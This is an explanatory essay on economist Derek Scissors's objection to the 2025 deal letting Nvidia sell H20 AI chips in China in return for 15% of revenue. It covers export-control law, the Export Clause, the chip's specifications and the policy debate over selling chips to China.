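# Derek Scissors on Nvidia's H20 sales to China and the 15% revenue-share deal

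## Scissors, the H20 chip and the reversal of July 2025

In August 2025 Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, objected to a deal that would let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H20 artificial intelligence chip in China in exchange for giving the US government 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's rival AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. President Donald Trump confirmed the arrangement on August 11. In an Associated Press story that day, which Fortune ran as *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Scissors called the payment an unconstitutional tax on exports, doubted that it would last, and warned against risking national security for revenue.

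Scissors has spent most of his career on China's economy and its dealings with the United States. He is a senior fellow at AEI and chief economist of the China Beige Book, a firm that sells data on the Chinese economy. He also wrote the China Global Investment Tracker, a public record of Chinese investment abroad. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's list of *Former Commission Members* shows that he was a commissioner for its 2021 and 2022 reports. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security, which is close to the question that the H20 raised. Scissors had also taken a public position on economic ties with China in general. The Wire China's interview *Derek Scissors on the Case for Partial Decoupling* (March 2022) discusses a policy of cutting some, but not all, trade, investment and technology links with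 China.

### How export controls and licenses work

An export control is a US rule that forbids or restricts sending certain goods or technology abroad, mainly for national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to issue such rules. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that act and the laws before it limit controls to genuine national security concerns.

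Within the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It keeps a list of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and a list of foreign companies and institutions it considers a risk. A firm that wants to ship a controlled item to a restricted destination or buyer must first apply for an export license for that shipment. Since October 2022, BIS's published guidance for the most powerful AI chips going to China has been a "presumption of denial", meaning an applicant should expect a refusal. But BIS can still approve some dual-use exports case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains.

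A license requirement is therefore not quite a ban. The government can stop a trade by requiring a license and not acting on the applications, then restart it by approving them, all without changing the published rules.

BIS can require a license without publishing a rule. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which says that particular shipments now need a license because of how the buyer may use the goods. Nvidia first faced the chip controls this way. In August 2022 officials privately told the company that it needed licenses for its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, and the general rule followed on October 7, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts.

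Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, so a chip can go from the factory to a Chinese customer without entering the United States. The US government regulates such sales through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made anywhere in the world using American technology or know-how. The first Trump administration applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration extended it to AI chips for China.

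### A chip made to fit under the limit

Nvidia answered each round of controls with a new product for China. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia kept the processing power the same and slowed the connection from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. It sold these chips as the A800 and H800. BIS closed that loophole in October 2023. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department had proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip about as good as the A800, but the White House and the other agencies overruled it.

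The limits BIS issued in 2023 rest on two measures. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that result divided by the area of the chip. A month after BIS issued the limits, Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368. For a chip of the H20's density, the restrictions began at 2,400.

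Neither measure included memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from the memory beside it, so Nvidia had no reason to cut it. Nvidia's specifications for the H20, the H100 and the later H200 compare as follows.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
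| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but about a fifth more memory bandwidth, so how the two chips compare depends on the task.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, by running huge amounts of text through it. The chip handles thousands of words at a time, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. The calculations take longer than the fetching, so processing power limits the speed of training. A company training on H20s would need six or seven of them to match one H100, not counting the extra cost of wiring them together.

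In inference, the running of a finished model, fetching data from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. A language model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's parameters again while doing only a little arithmetic with each. An H20 can read through a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can generate text faster for a single user. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave the same figure of roughly 20% for the H20's lead at inference in the spring of 2025. The gap narrows or reverses when a chip serves many users at once, because each pass through memory is then used for many calculations.

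In 2023 this looked like a reasonable place to draw the line, since officials worried mostly about who could train the largest models. By early 2025 it looked less reasonable, because developers had begun to rely more on inference. They let models reason at length before replying, which improved the answers, and they used inference within training to generate practice data and run trial-and-error learning. The Institute for Progress therefore argued that BIS should count memory bandwidth too. It also thought it likely that the Chinese company Tencent had already trained a large model on H20s, which would mean the chip was usable for training despite being weak at it.

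### From the April letter to the July announcement

China was a large market for Nvidia, but its share of the company's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, even as sales there nearly tripled. By the spring of 2025, three Chinese firms, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress urged BIS to block the shipments under an existing rule that bars even weaker chips from going to China if the buyer will put them in a supercomputer. It estimated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the chips over some 500 separate data centers with fewer than 2,700 in each, an arrangement nobody uses for AI data centers.

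BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter on April 9. The letter was not public at first, and on April 14 Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge*, was still arguing against sales he took to be continuing. Nvidia then disclosed that it needed a license for the H20 and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The government's stated reason was that H20s might end up in Chinese supercomputers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge for canceled orders, which Consensus Drift's *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?* ties to the April restriction. AMD's MI308 fell under the same requirement, and AMD had proportionally more at stake because 24% of its 2024 revenue came from China, as *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs* reports.

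The United States and China were also in a trade war. On April 4 China had answered Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. American carmakers warned that they might have to stop assembly lines. On April 9, the date of the letter to Nvidia, the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. The two governments met in Geneva in May and again in London on June 9 and 10. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (2025), China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed on June 27 that China would speed up rare earth exports and the United States would lift related restrictions. BIS followed in July by dropping a license requirement on chip-design software that it had imposed in May.

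At that point the H20 did not seem to be part of the bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that there had been no quid pro quo. When asked whether the administration meant to loosen chip controls, he cited the H20 restriction as proof that it was doing the opposite.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had meanwhile been lobbying for months to have the restriction lifted. He met Trump at the White House on July 10 and then left for Beijing. On July 14 Nvidia said that it was applying for licenses to sell the H20 in China and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to resume AI chip exports to China* (2025) reported that AMD also expected to resume sales of the MI308, and that shares in both companies jumped on July 15. Neither company could ship its chips to China until it received the licenses.

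Officials explained the change on July 15. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, told CNBC that the chips had been part of the agreement on magnets. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) quotes him as saying "we told them that we would start to resell them". Bessent now called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", though he also said that the sales could go ahead because Huawei already had an equivalent product. Over the following months, people argued at length about whether Huawei did have an equivalent and whether selling the H20 was wise in any case.

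These explanations are hard to reconcile with what the administration had said in the spring. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note on the reversal, observes that officials had not previously described the April restriction as a bargaining tool, and that Lutnick's account contradicted Bessent's testimony. The dates somewhat support the July version, since the letter went out on the day of the tariff increase. But the administration had been discussing limits on the H20 since January, well before the tariff fight, and the leaders of the House committee on China had warned about the chip that same month. It seems more likely that officials restricted the H20 for security reasons and later found that they could bargain with the restriction. BIS never followed the April letter with a published rule, which made a trade easier because officials could allow sales by approving applications,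 without repealing a regulation.

Whatever the original motive, the United States had now brought security controls into trade talks, which earlier administrations had refused to do, above all with China. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that Beijing had sought for more than 40 years to make the controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

Scissors seems to have made no public comment on the July decision when it was announced; his earliest known remarks on the H20 sales date from August 11. In December 2025, Scissors and Cooper (2025) wrote in *Trump is placating China*, a Washington Post opinion piece, that Trump had "repeatedly given ground" to China since April. They began their account with the rare earth restrictions of April 4. That period includes the July reversal, but they were writing five months after it and following a bigger concession,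 the approval of the H200 for Chinese buyers.

Nvidia, Bessent and Lutnick did not mention a payment to the government in their July statements. The promised deliveries did not begin as soon as Nvidia had hoped. On August 11, four weeks after its announcement, the company said it had not shipped an H20 to China for months.

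## August 2025: the objection to the 15% payment

According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Huang and Trump agreed on August 6 that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and two days later the Commerce Department approved the licenses Nvidia needed to deliver the chips. At a news conference on August 11, Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. Ruwitch (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, quotes him as telling Huang that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something". Trump did not mention AMD that day, but the Financial Times and other outlets had reported that it would pay the same share on its MI308.

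The 15% comes out of revenue, not profit. Chinese orders that spring work out to about $12,300 a chip, so the government's share would be roughly $1,850 on each H20. Nvidia would not confirm the 15% figure, and the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details days later.

Scissors responded on August 11. His only known public comment on the payment is seven sentences in an Associated Press story that Fortune carried. He said, "There's no precedent for this, probably because export taxes are unconstitutional." He considered 15% of sales revenue about as standard a tax as one could find, even though officials called it a fee, and so he did not think the arrangement was "at all durable".

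If the payment did last, Scissors argued, either prominent companies would face a possible export tax on their goods, or the tax would apply only in exceptional situations, "such as changing export controls". In the second case, the country would be risking national security for tax revenue, "which is effectively the same as cutting the defense budget".

So the prediction rests on the law, and the warning about security applies only if the prediction fails. The two can be judged separately.

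### Is it a tax on exports?

The Export Clause of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." Southern delegates proposed it in 1787 because they feared a northern-controlled Congress would raise too much of its money from southern exports. Courts have seldom interpreted it. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has studied the clause, told Fortune (2025) that the Supreme Court had gone about 70 years without an Export Clause case before it took two in the 1990s, both of which the government lost.

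In the first case, IBM shipped products to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured the shipments with foreign companies, and a federal tax applied to the premiums. The tax did not single out exports, and the government argued that the clause should allow such general taxes. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to two that the clause forbids any federal tax on goods in the course of export, even one that falls equally on goods sold at home. A charge that applies only to sales in China is harder to defend than a general tax.

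According to the opinion, the government may tax goods before they start on their way abroad, and it may tax an exporter's net income, as the Court decided in *Peck v. Lowe* in 1918. Clark Packard, a trade policy analyst, suggested that *Peck* might protect the chip deal. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, replied that *Peck* covers only a general tax that treats export income like any other income, and the 15% payment applies to two firms' sales of particular chips to one country. A 1923 case seems closer to the facts of the chip deal. In that case, the Court struck down a tax on the export sale of baseball equipment because the sale took place when the seller handed the goods to the carrier.

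The second case from the 1990s bears on Scissors's point about the word "fee". A 1986 law required shippers to pay a percentage of the value of cargo passing through American ports, 0.125% by the time of the case, into a fund for harbor maintenance. The government defended this as a "user fee", meaning a payment for a service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it was a tax and that exporters did not owe it, repeating a line from an 1876 decision, "we must regard things rather than names".

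The 1876 case is an example of a real fee. Congress had exempted exported tobacco from a tax but, to prevent fraud, required a 25-cent stamp on each package. The Court allowed the charge because it paid for the stamp system and did not rise with the size or value of the package. The harbor charge failed that test because it was based on the value of the cargo, which has little to do with how much dredging a ship needs.

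The 15% payment fails the test more plainly. Its rate is 120 times that of the harbor tax, and BIS does no more work on a license application when the chips cost more. Jensen said the payment was clearly not a user fee and that he did not see "what else it could be characterized as" except a tax. He and Eric Talley of Columbia Law School knew of no earlier case like it, which supports Scissors on precedent. Jeremy Iloulian, a trade lawyer, was less sure, telling BNN Bloomberg (2025) that it was hard to tell whether the payment would count as an export tax.

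The last four words of the clause, "exported from any State", pose a bigger difficulty. TSMC makes the H20 and the MI308 mainly in Taiwan, and Reason (2025) quotes Packard as saying that this might give the deal more legal cover. William Reinsch likewise notes in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* that the chips are subject to US export controls, but many never leave from an American state. Dong (2026) strongly opposes the payment in the legal analysis *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, but concedes that some cases limit the clause to goods shipped from US soil, though the Supreme Court has not directly decided the question.

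In his remarks, Scissors does not address whether the Constitution's ban on export taxes covers an H20 shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai. His statement that "Export taxes are unconstitutional" is generally correct, and the payment looks like a tax. But a court could accept both points and still find that the ban does not cover such a shipment. The objection is stronger against the 25% charge that replaced the 15% in the next round of chip sales, because those chips had to pass through the United States.

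### The ban on license fees

Scissors did not mention the law that applies most directly to the payment. The Export Control Reform Act, which gives the Bureau of Industry and Security its power over chip exports, provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)).

The ban on fees covers even H20s shipped from Taiwan to China, because they still need a US license. If the payment is a tax, it raises problems under the Export Clause, at least for goods leaving the United States, and under the rule that only Congress can levy taxes. Calling it a fee to avoid those problems brings it closer to the wording of the statute's ban.

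The government could still argue that section 4815(c) forbids only charges for handling an application, such as a filing fee, and not a share of later sales. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), found no court decision interpreting the ban, and so considered it hard to predict how judges would apply it to the later 25% charge. The narrow reading seems weak for the 15% payment, though, because "in connection with" is a broad phrase and Trump himself described the money as the condition for his approval.

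The act also shields BIS's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Dong argues that judges can still intervene when an agency violates a specific and mandatory prohibition, and that earlier plaintiffs against BIS could not cite one. Dong works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, and wants someone to bring a case, but the point about the statute does not depend on that. Reinsch, who has no evident stake in a lawsuit, also thought the ban would be hard to get around.

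### Consent, and who could sue

Because Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, the government could argue that the payments were voluntary and therefore neither a tax nor a fee. The Tax Policy Center doubted that they were voluntary, since the companies could not get licenses without them. Somin argued that even voluntary consent would make no difference. If it did, the government could demand extra taxes in return for any discretionary decision, including whether to protect someone from crime or foreign attack.

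Talley offered a more sympathetic way to see the deal, although he also said it had "the smell of a governmental shakedown". The government may lawfully ban the export of some goods to China for security reasons, and in economic terms a ban is like an infinite tax, so a 15% charge is milder. Under the Supreme Court's opinion in the IBM case, however, the power to forbid a sale does not include the power to charge for it, at least where the Export Clause applies. The Court explained that the clause "specifically prohibits Congress from regulating international commerce through export taxes".

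Most of the commentators thought the payment was illegal for one reason or another, but they were much less confident that a court would ever rule against it. To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show that the government's action caused it a real injury that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs, but they had little reason to sue. If they won, the government could refuse the licenses, and they would lose the 85% of their Chinese revenue that the deal let them keep.

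Other possible plaintiffs are less certain. Somin suggested competitors and state governments. Dong's much longer list includes cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American buyers who might wait longer for chips, and states that would collect less tax on Nvidia's profits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said shareholders might sue the companies for giving revenue away, but added that they might prefer getting most of the money to getting none. Two Nvidia shareholders did go to court in Delaware in January 2026 over the later 25% charge, but they asked for company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

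Scissors's step from "unconstitutional" to "not durable" looks weakest here. Somin agreed with him about the Constitution but predicted that Trump would probably get away with the payment for the time being. The older cases support Somin's forecast. Congress imposed the harbor tax on exporters in 1986, and it lasted until the Supreme Court ruled in 1998, even though exporters were paying it openly under a published statute and some 4,000 lawsuits over it were pending by then. An illegal payment that suits both sides could last longer.

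Congress could also have acted. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls" on August 11 and said he would ask for its legal basis. In September, 15 Democrats on the House's tax-writing committee asked Trump to reverse what they called an export tax (Office of Linda T. Sánchez, *Sánchez, Ways and Means colleagues to Trump*, 2025). On November 10, Krishnamoorthi and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill against fees for export licenses (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump's Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025). But Democrats were in the minority, and the bill would largely forbid what section 4815(c) already seems to forbid.

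### If the payment lasted

Scissors thought that a lasting charge would either threaten prominent exporters generally or stay confined to special cases such as export controls. But the harms of both outcomes can occur together. If the government charged for licenses on many controlled products, a wide range of companies would face the tax, and officials would have a financial reason to approve risky sales in each of those industries. Peter Harrell, a White House official under Biden, raised this concern in Export Compliance Daily (2025), warning of "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies that want the cash.

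On August 13, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Bloomberg that the deal was unique for now, but that the government had "the model and the beta test", and he asked, "why not expand it?" He could see it in other industries over time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025). His remarks partly support Scissors, who had spoken only of a "possible" tax that companies "must consider". They gave exporters reason to consider one, whether or not Bessent ever extends the charge.

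It is weaker evidence that the charge would spread. Two weeks later, Bessent told Fox Business that the government might take stakes in companies in other industries, such as shipbuilding, though a stake in Nvidia was "not on the table" (Taipei Times, 2025). Unlike the charge, a stake gives the government a share of a company's value without taxing its exports.

The chip deal would also be hard to copy in practice, because it depended on Nvidia needing a license that the government could withhold. A soybean exporter normally needs no license, so officials have nothing to offer in return for 15%. Soybeans also leave from an American state, unlike chips made abroad, so a charge on them would clearly fall under the Export Clause. Harrell expected that Nvidia and AMD would not sue but that "other exporters will eventually sue" if such fees became routine. The payment was therefore safest from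 legal challenge when limited to willing companies and controlled chips made abroad, which is the case in which Scissors feared for national security.

Even there, a payment does not necessarily lead to the result he fears. Suppose officials decide on security grounds alone that a chip is safe to sell, and only afterward ask for money. The payment may still be illegal, but it has not led them to accept any extra risk. The administration could argue that this is what happened with the H20, since it promised the licenses in July without mentioning a payment and maintained that an old chip posed little danger. The licenses, however, did not arrive until Huang had agreed to pay. The money clearly affected when Nvidia could ship. Whether it affected the decision to allow the sales is less clear, and a single deal cannot settle the question. Harrell's worry about incentives applies more strongly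 to the next decision, when officials already know that a license brings in revenue.

### The defense budget comparison

Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in its last full fiscal year, which ended in January 2025. Fifteen percent of that is $2.55 billion. The Pentagon's 2025 budget was roughly $850 billion, so the payment would equal 0.3% of it, or what the Pentagon spends in about 26 hours.

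The $17 billion includes everything Nvidia sold in China, not only H20s, so the deal could have raised at most $2.55 billion on that year's sales, though later years could bring in more. *Economist Slams Trump Administration's Rumored Move To Tax Nvidia-AMD's China Chip Revenue* (Shanthi M, 2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia would have sold $23 billion of H20s in 2025 without the April restriction. The 15% share of that would have been $3.45 billion. Another research firm, cited by the Tax Policy Center, expected about $2 billion. The highest figure came from the Financial Times, quoted by the Cato Institute, which put the "price tag" on national security at $7.5 billion, though probably half that in practice. Raising the full $7.5 billion would take $50 billion of sales a year, and it would still be less than 1% of the defense budget.

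Scissors gave no figures, but his comparison to a defense cut does not require the amounts to match. A defense cut leaves the government with more money and the country with less military strength. If selling H20s helps China's military, the deal also raises money while weakening the US militarily relative to China. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a 'model'* that Bessent said the proceeds would go toward the national debt. That makes the comparison closer, since the money would not go back into defense. One difference is that Congress votes on the defense budget but never voted on this deal.

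The arithmetic does show how little the government stood to gain. On revenue alone, the deal makes sense only if the United States could undo the damage to its security for less than about $2.55 billion a year, roughly the price of one new destroyer. The deal would be a very bad trade if the H20 gave China a serious military advantage, but even $2 billion would be worth having if the chip gave China almost nothing.

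The amount of revenue does not show which of these is true, because it measures only what Chinese customers spend on chips. It does not measure what they could do with the chips, or anything else the United States received. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, argued that access to rare earths could bring security benefits that offset some of the risk from H20 sales, although it too thought the payment cast doubt on the security case for the controls. Estimating the loss would require knowing how much the H20 would add to the computing power that Chinese companies could get elsewhere, and how much of it would reach the military. Scissors did not estimate either.

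## August to November 2025: the argument over selling chips to China

The potential harm to the United States from H20 sales depends partly on what Chinese companies would do without the chips. The administration expected these companies to turn to Huawei and thought the United States would be safer if they stayed with Nvidia.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told CNBC in July that the aim was to "keep one step ahead" of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*. The stack is the chips plus the software that programmers use to run AI models on them. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting some of that software, so developers who start with Nvidia have a reason to stay.

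### The case for selling

A shortage of American chips gives Huawei extra customers, and so more money and more reason to improve. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extends this argument to the rest of the world. Huawei already has a strong position in phones and other connected devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. The commentary predicts that future AI systems will split their work between such devices and data centers, which would give a country full of Huawei devices a reason to choose Huawei for its data centers too. Buyers will still prefer American chips while those are clearly better, but if the gap becomes small, the devices could lead them to choose Huawei. Brookings therefore recommends selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips, to weaken the incentive to close the gap.

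Treasury Secretary Bessent had the same worry. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) quotes him as saying he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Nvidia told the Associated Press that America "cannot repeat 5G", meaning the mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier. Its statement appeared in the same Fortune story as Scissors's comments.

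The other argument was about funding research. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so companies need sales abroad, and China is one of the largest markets. This seems the weakest part of the case when applied to Nvidia. Most of its revenue already came from outside China, and customers there wanted more AI chips than the industry could make.

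ITIF also cites Huawei's history as evidence that controls backfire. In 2019 TSMC was making Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in Taiwan. US restrictions forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version, the 910B. In the spring of 2025 analysts expected the next version, the 910C, to match Nvidia's H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost. But the restrictions also slowed Huawei. It needed about three years to improve slightly on the 910, and by then Nvidia had released the H100.

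China's government was also funding a domestic chip industry well before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. ITIF lists national investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. So the controls may have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they did not start it. Rhodium Group thinks the 2022 controls "turbocharged" the drive, yet doubts that selling the H20 would reverse it. Chinese officials had seen Washington cut off supplies once and had good reason to expect it again. By August they were warning some companies against using Nvidia's chips.

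Private Chinese companies did not necessarily share their government's preference. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that firms such as Alibaba and Tencent "really need those chips" and would keep buying them despite official guidance. The case for selling depends heavily on Wang being right.

### The security case

On July 28 twenty national security experts wrote to Lutnick asking him to reconsider. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Obama. The signatories called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities", according to Nextgov, and warned that China would use the computing power to modernize and expand its military. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the administration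 could see and control every sale.

In The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025), Pottinger and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, wrote that H20s had been instrumental to the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world that January. DeepSeek's chief executive had called bans on advanced chips the company's biggest challenge, and in May a Tencent executive said that the H20 ban would widen the American lead. These statements count against Nvidia's claim, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*, that the controls "didn't slow China". The H20 restriction had also lasted only about three months when Nvidia said this, too short a time to show much.

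Pottinger and Tobin's evidence about the military is less direct. They cite procurement records in which the Chinese military tried to buy Nvidia chips for weapons systems, including robotic dogs. They also cite the software company Cadence, which pleaded guilty to violating export controls after its chip-design technology reached China's hypersonic missile program. The Cadence case shows that controlled technology can reach the military through intermediaries, but neither it nor the procurement records show how many H20s the military would get.

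They counter Lutnick's idea of addiction with the examples of Nortel and Lucent, two North American telecom companies that expected the Chinese market to secure their future. They say Huawei and other Chinese firms absorbed the two companies' expertise, displaced them in China and then beat them abroad. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar point about the H20. In *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, he notes that American companies have accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology in telecommunications, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors.

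Dependence would also give Washington less leverage than Lutnick implied. In a trade dispute, the United States could threaten to stop future deliveries, but the chips already sold would keep working.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued that export limits should depend on what Chinese firms can make themselves rather than on how a chip compares with other American ones. Lutnick used nearly the same standard, but he wanted to sell something one step better than China's own chips, while Moolenaar wanted China's own level to guide the limit.

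This points to a difficulty in the case for selling. If the H20 is no better than Huawei's chips, as Bessent implied in July, it adds little to what China can do, but Chinese developers also have little reason to depend on it. If it is much better, they may well depend on it, because it lets them build AI systems they otherwise could not. Software partly resolves this, since a developer might choose an H20 over an equally powerful Huawei chip to avoid rewriting code. The difficulty remains if Huawei can match the H20 but cannot make enough chips to meet demand, because each imported H20 then adds to China's total computing power.

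Observers disagreed about how good Huawei's chips were. Gordon wrote that they lagged behind Nvidia's best but compared favorably with what Nvidia could sell in China. In December, the analyst Gregory Allen called them "lousy" in Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Nvidia had deliberately made the H20 weak, so a Huawei chip could be far behind Nvidia's best and still compete with the H20.

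### Scissors on unreliable partners

Scissors did not address the addiction argument in his August 11 comments. He gave his fullest account of how he thinks about trade with China in an interview with Juliette Sellgren, recorded on August 27 for her podcast episode *Is China Really a Threat?* (2025). The H20 does not come up in the interview.

Scissors began with a standard result in economics, that a country gains from free trade even when its partner does not trade freely. He describes himself as a free-market economist and accepts this for any single year, but he argues that trade that benefits a country each year can still leave it worse off over time. A country that buys from a large partner year after year comes to depend on it. If the partner then stops selling, the result could be shortages, a depression or, in the case of medicines, early deaths. Scissors asked whether the earlier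 years of trade would still look like a gain after that.

In an invented example, trade brings a gain of 1 each year for 20 years, and a cutoff at the end would cause a loss of 100. The trade is then worth having only if the chance of a cutoff is below 20%. Scissors called the risk with China high, though less than 50%, and gave no closer estimate. His argument can hold at a risk below 50% if the damage would be severe enough.

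Scissors thinks China may end profitable trade even when doing so harms China, because the Communist Party is trying to stay in power, not to make the country as rich as possible. Economists usually assume that a trading partner will not harm itself in this way. His example was the recent magnet shortage, which he said had forced the Trump administration to abandon its trade policy toward China. In *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, an AEI report published two days before the interview, Scissors (2025) reduces the argument to the revised rule that "free trade with reliable partners is always better".

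Scissors compared decoupling to insurance against a house fire. He said that prices would rise or quality would suffer, and that there would be little benefit in the first few years. He recalled telling a hawkish senator that his proposals might push the Nasdaq stock index down by 15% to 20% for a time, and the senator answered that he did not want to do that. Scissors would prefer to give companies three years to remove China from the supply chains of goods they sell in the United States, in every sector that matters. He would accept subsidies for production outside China if that were all Congress would pass.

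Scissors's reasoning concerns American dependence on Chinese goods. With the H20, China is the buyer and the United States is the supplier that might cut it off, as Washington had just done in April. His reasoning therefore does not show that selling the chip is dangerous, but it does suggest why Lutnick's plan might fail. Scissors gives Americans a reason to avoid relying on Chinese magnets, and a government that cares more about power than wealth would have the same reason to avoid relying on Nvidia, even if Nvidia's chips were the better purchase each year.

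That step is a reconstruction, but Scissors already had the main premise in August 2025, when he wrote in an AEI report that since 2018 China has explicitly aimed to rely less on the world while making the world rely more on China. He drew the conclusion himself fifteen months later in *US-China* (Scissors 2026), whose full title includes "You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab". He writes there that Huang and others fail to grasp Xi Jinping's intent to make China less dependent.

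Scissors also disagreed with ITIF about research, again without mentioning AI chips. He told Sellgren that China's growing economic weight had depressed American spending on research and development, because subsidized Chinese competitors put some American firms out of business and intellectual property theft lowers the return on invention. ITIF counts what an American company earns from selling to China this year, while Scissors considers what it may later lose to competitors that grow up there. Both effects could be real for Nvidia, but neither source compares their size.

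### Technology transfer and the Emirates

By November the argument had shifted to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Bessent suggested that the United States might sell them to China in 12 to 24 months, once Nvidia had better ones. The Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips* includes responses from Scissors, Sobolik and William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official now at CSIS.

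Scissors thought the chips themselves were the smaller problem. "We're not protecting the tech," he said. In his view, the United States helps China "climb the ladder" by doing too little to prevent intellectual property theft or punish firms that transfer technology illegally. He had the same worry about the United Arab Emirates, which does a lot of business with China. Microsoft had just announced that it would ship 60,000 Nvidia chips there, including Blackwells, under what it called stringent safeguards. Scissors did not expect the Emirates to hand all the chips over to China, but said that anything China could learn from Nvidia's chips "it has learned already or will learn from the UAE". Neither these remarks nor the podcast was about the H20.

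Reinsch described Bessent's idea as a return to an older "run-faster" policy, in which the United States sells its older chips and its companies spend the proceeds on developing the next generation to stay ahead. Sobolik objected to measuring a chip only against Nvidia's newer products. He wanted to compare a Blackwell in one or two years with the best chip Huawei could make by then, and to refuse the sale if the gap was large. His test is better for judging what a sale would add to China's abilities, because a chip can be old by Nvidia's standards and still far beyond anything made in China.

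The H20 is much weaker than Blackwell and does better by either standard. Sobolik still opposed selling it, arguing that Chinese firms steal technology. Reinsch tolerated the sale of older chips but objected to the 15% payment. In August he told the journalist Snider that it "essentially says our national security is up for sale".

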